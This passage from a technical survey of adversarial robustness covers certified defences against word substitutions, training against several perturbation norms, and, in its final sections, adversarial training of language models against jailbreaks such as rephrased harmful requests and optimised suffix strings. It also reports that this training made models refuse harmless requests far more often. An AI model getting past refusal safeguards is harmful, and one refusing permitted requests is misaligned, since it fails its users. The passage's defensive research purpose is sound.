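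Gradient search, the usual method for norm balls, also worked poorly for rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 gradient steps on the angle and the two shifts, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had 62.7% accuracy. Trying ten random transformations lowered this to 20.1%, and trying the full grid lowered it to 2.8%. The loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient steps get stuck on them. With only three numbers to vary, searching an explicit list is feasible and more reliable. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) checked a finer grid of 7,500 transformations and found only slightly lower accuracy, so such a list can approximate the continuous set well.

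### Word substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies lists that are too long to search. The adversary may replace every word of a text with one of up to eight similar words. Film reviews in the IMDB data set then have a median of 10^31 versions each, and a maximum of 10^271. As with other long lists, the main difficulty is finding the worst version rather than collecting enough data.

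Defending a classifier by making it treat interchangeable words as identical can also merge words with opposite meanings, because chains of similar words can connect them. Jia and colleagues found that this defence would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead adapted *interval bound propagation*, a method for certifying image classifiers against l-infinity balls. The network represents each word as a vector of numbers. For each coordinate, the method records the lowest and highest value among the permitted words, which gives the smallest box that contains all their vectors. The box is an l-infinity ball whose radius may differ between coordinates. If its centre is c and its half-widths are r₁, r₂, …, the lowest value of a linear function w·z on the box is

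w·c − (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …),

which is the formula for the worst-case margin in the ball model, with a separate radius for each coordinate. The method computes such a range for every unit in a layer, uses these ranges as the box for the next layer, and continues to the output. If even the worst output in the final range gives the correct label, the network is right on every version of the text.

For example, suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6), and w = (2, −1). The words score −0.1, 0.5 and 0, so the true minimum is −0.1. The box has centre (0.3, 0.45) and half-widths 0.1 and 0.15, so its lowest score is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2. This minimum occurs at the corner (0.2, 0.6), which is not the vector of any word. The bound is valid but 0.1 too low, and the gap can grow from layer to layer.

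Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to make the certified bound small. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors, applied before computing the boxes, so that groups of similar words would fit their boxes more tightly. Without it, they could not get certified accuracy on reviews above 52.2%. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with *data augmentation*, which adds four random versions of each text to the training set. The second task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures given for each task.

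| Training | Reviews: certified | Reviews: under attack | Sentence pairs: certified | Sentence pairs: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

Random examples helped much less on reviews, where the lists are longer. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for reviews and from 83% to 79% for sentence pairs. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

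So a method built for the ball can work on a discrete set, provided the items have vectors that fit into a small box. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter shape, a simplex with the permitted alternatives at its corners. A linear function takes its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so in the example this gives the exact value, −0.1. Network depth is a more serious limitation. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds became too loose to use on BERT, a deep language model. The paper's own method avoids this problem and certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

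### Several kinds of perturbation at once

If a defence does not carry over, the learner can train on the union of the sets it expects to face. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to the union can be impossible even when each set is easy to handle alone. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

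One adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.06, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature has a robust error of 5% against it. The other adversary can make changes with a total size of up to 2, measured in the l1 norm, and a classifier that adds up the weak features has a robust error of about 0.14% against it.

No classifier does well against both the l-infinity and the l1 adversary. The l-infinity adversary can shift the weak features of a positive input until they look negative, leaving the strong feature unchanged. The l1 adversary can reverse the strong feature of a negative input. Both altered inputs then have the strong feature of a positive input and the weak features of a negative one, with the same distribution, so a classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 1. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the average of the two robust errors is at least 1/2,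 which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity and spatial perturbations; the latter can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it. They acknowledge that real data are much more complicated, so they also trained networks on whichever type of perturbation did more damage to each example. In the table, "best possible" is the lower of the accuracies of two networks, each trained and tested on one type. A single network would match it if it could resist both types with no loss of accuracy. The last column is for an adversary who can mix the two types in one input, for example half the permitted rotation with half the permitted l-infinity noise.

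| Data and perturbations | Trained on l-infinity only | Trained on both | Best possible | Trained on both, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l-infinity and spatial | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and spatial | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |

Training on the union works far better than relying on one defence to carry over, but it lowers accuracy by five to eight points. The CIFAR-10 networks had 100% training accuracy, so the drop appeared only on new images. Overlap between the training images cannot explain it. The networks may have needed more data or memorised examples because they learned no features that resist both types.

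Mixing helped the adversary much less when both sets were norm balls. For a linear classifier, it does not help at all. If one perturbation at full strength lowers the margin by a and the other by b, a mixture with shares β and 1 − β lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is at most the larger of a and b. This argument does not extend to rotations, because their effect on the margin is not linear in this way.

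The worst result was on handwritten digits with three norms. Separate networks resisted l1, Euclidean and l-infinity attacks well, but a network trained on all three was only about 50% accurate when the attacker could use any of them. Training had made it ignore small pixel values, which defends against l-infinity noise but leaves the gradient at zero for dark pixels. Gradient-based l1 and Euclidean attacks therefore failed during training, and the network seemed robust in both norms until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that do not use gradients.

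Recent work still finds these problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard in several norms. Compared with their l-infinity accuracy, their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across norms and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. Models trained against l-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that it is often difficult to train a model from scratch to resist several types of attack, so practitioners commonly fine-tune an existing model instead.

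All these methods require knowing the perturbation types in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) treats unforeseen attacks as a separate problem. Earlier methods for that problem added penalties during training to improve generalisation to new attacks. The paper's method keeps adapting the model as new attacks appear.

### From one norm to another

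A certificate for one norm also guarantees some robustness in another, because a ball in one norm contains a smaller ball in the other. A perturbation of Euclidean length at most r also has l-infinity norm at most r, so an l-infinity certificate for 8/255 covers a Euclidean radius of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual Euclidean benchmark of 0.5. Conversely, a Euclidean certificate for 0.5 covers an l-infinity radius of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, for a small colour image with 3072 values.

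Robustness in two norms can imply more than robustness in either alone. For a linear classifier with weights w, an l1 adversary with budget s lowers the margin by s times the largest absolute weight, an l-infinity adversary with radius r lowers it by r‖w‖₁, and a Euclidean adversary with radius R lowers it by R‖w‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most the largest absolute weight times ‖w‖₁, the Euclidean adversary lowers the margin no more than the stronger of the other two as long as R ≤ √(sr). With s = 12 and r = 8/255, robustness to both adversaries covers a Euclidean radius of 0.61, whereas the l1 ball alone contains a Euclidean ball of radius only 0.22. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* mentions a related result for networks by Croce and Hein, who derive certificates for all l_p norms from certificates for l1 and l-infinity.

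*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) shows that not knowing the metric can make robustness much harder to achieve. In a simplified version of its construction, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its label, each with its own very long key. The adversary can replace one copy, and the metric determines which. A learner who knows the metric can store the key to a copy that the adversary cannot replace. If the adversary chooses the metric after training, a model with room for only one key fails, because the adversary can replace the one copy the model can read. A model with all three keys can take a majority vote and is robust under every metric.

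The general theorem has n copies instead of three. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model of some size ℓ is enough when the metric is known, but an adversary who picks the metric later can fool every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2. The obstacle is the size of the model, not the amount of data. Döttling and colleagues designed the problem to have this property, so we cannot infer from the theorem how much larger an image classifier would have to be.

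### Combining specialised networks

Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. This warning also applies to adapting the vote over three keys to combine networks that each resist a different perturbation. If three networks vote and each resists attacks in only one norm, an l1 attack can fool two of them and so change the outcome. In bagging, every member trains against the same perturbation map, so this example is no evidence against the bagging theorems.

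Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, also argue that averaging predictions dilutes the specialist's contribution. Their network has several versions of its most sensitive layers and a router that chooses one version for each input. The versions come from networks on a path between an l1-trained network and an l-infinity-trained one. Because an attack might steer an input to the wrong specialist, they use only networks whose worst-norm accuracy is within two points of the best on the path.

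This raised accuracy against the union of l1, Euclidean and l-infinity attacks by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet, over the better of two earlier methods. Accuracy against the union is still low. On CIFAR-100 it can be at most 19.7%, the new network's accuracy under l-infinity attack at 8/255, compared with 58.3% on clean images.

Engstrom and colleagues had better results with a vote in which the same network classified several random rotations and shifts of each image and they returned the most common label. This raised accuracy on the grid from 71.2% to 81.5% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst of ten transformations from a slightly larger range, but lowered it from 26.0% to 18.8% for the ordinary network on digits.

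### Text and its embeddings

Language models allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of adversary. An adversary who can only submit text has a finite set of alternatives, but a trainer with access to the model can also perturb the tokens' vectors, called *embeddings*, inside a ball. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that finding the worst text is a hard combinatorial problem, while gradients can guide a search in the embedding space. Robustness here usually means that the model still refuses a harmful request after someone has reworded it or added text to it.

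*MixAT* (2025) compared training against four sets of perturbations: a Euclidean ball around the embeddings of the request, a set of rephrasings, the union of the two, and a ball around the embeddings of each rephrasing. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training perturbations | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
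|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Ball around the request | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rephrasings | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Union of both | 22.5% | 37.5% | not given | not given |
| Ball around each rephrasing | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |

Each kind of training defended better than the other against one kind of attack. On Zephyr-7B, training on rephrasings cut the success rate of rephrased requests from 87.5% to 2.5%, but requests ending in an optimised string of tokens still succeeded 55% of the time. Training on bounded-norm perturbations cut the success rate of requests with those strings to 12.5%, but rephrased requests still succeeded 25% of the time. Training on perturbed rephrasings did better than training on the plain union of rephrasings and perturbations, though on Zephyr-7B the difference was only three requests out of 40.

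The combined method also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% of harmless test requests before training and 74% afterwards, and Llama3-8B went from 98% to 40%. But training on the ball alone also reduced both models' rates to about 50%.

It is not obvious why the ball should help against added strings at all. The perturbed request has as many embeddings as the original, so a longer request is never in the ball. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model, a linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains N solved examples, and the adversary can change the inputs of the last M of them by up to a distance s each. If training perturbs the embeddings by up to r, the robust error is at most of order

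(1 + Ms²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)/(σ_min⁴ + r⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger r lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings in training can protect against changes to the inputs themselves.

This is only a partial explanation. Training at a different radius may also change the singular values, and the constant does not shrink. The adversary in the theorem moves vectors by small distances, whereas a real adversary has to choose whole tokens.

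Fu and Wang also trained six language models on embedding perturbations and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The training reduced the success rate of one attack, which adds an optimised string, from 84.6% to 12.6% for Vicuna-7B and from 74.6% to 7.4% for Mistral-7B. However, it also made their ordinary answers worse, as measured by how often a judge preferred them to a reference model's answers. This share fell from 76.9% to 36.7% for Vicuna-7B and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B. Penalising unequal singular values, as the bound suggests, raised the share to 65.1% for Vicuna-7B and 29.1% for Mistral-7B, with similar robustness to this attack. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same penalty lowered the share from 45.7% to 29.7%.

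Robustness can also carry over from one set of texts to a larger one. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence from Fu and co-authors (2025) that training on added strings of length n protects against added strings of length on the order of n². There are vastly more possible strings of the longer length.
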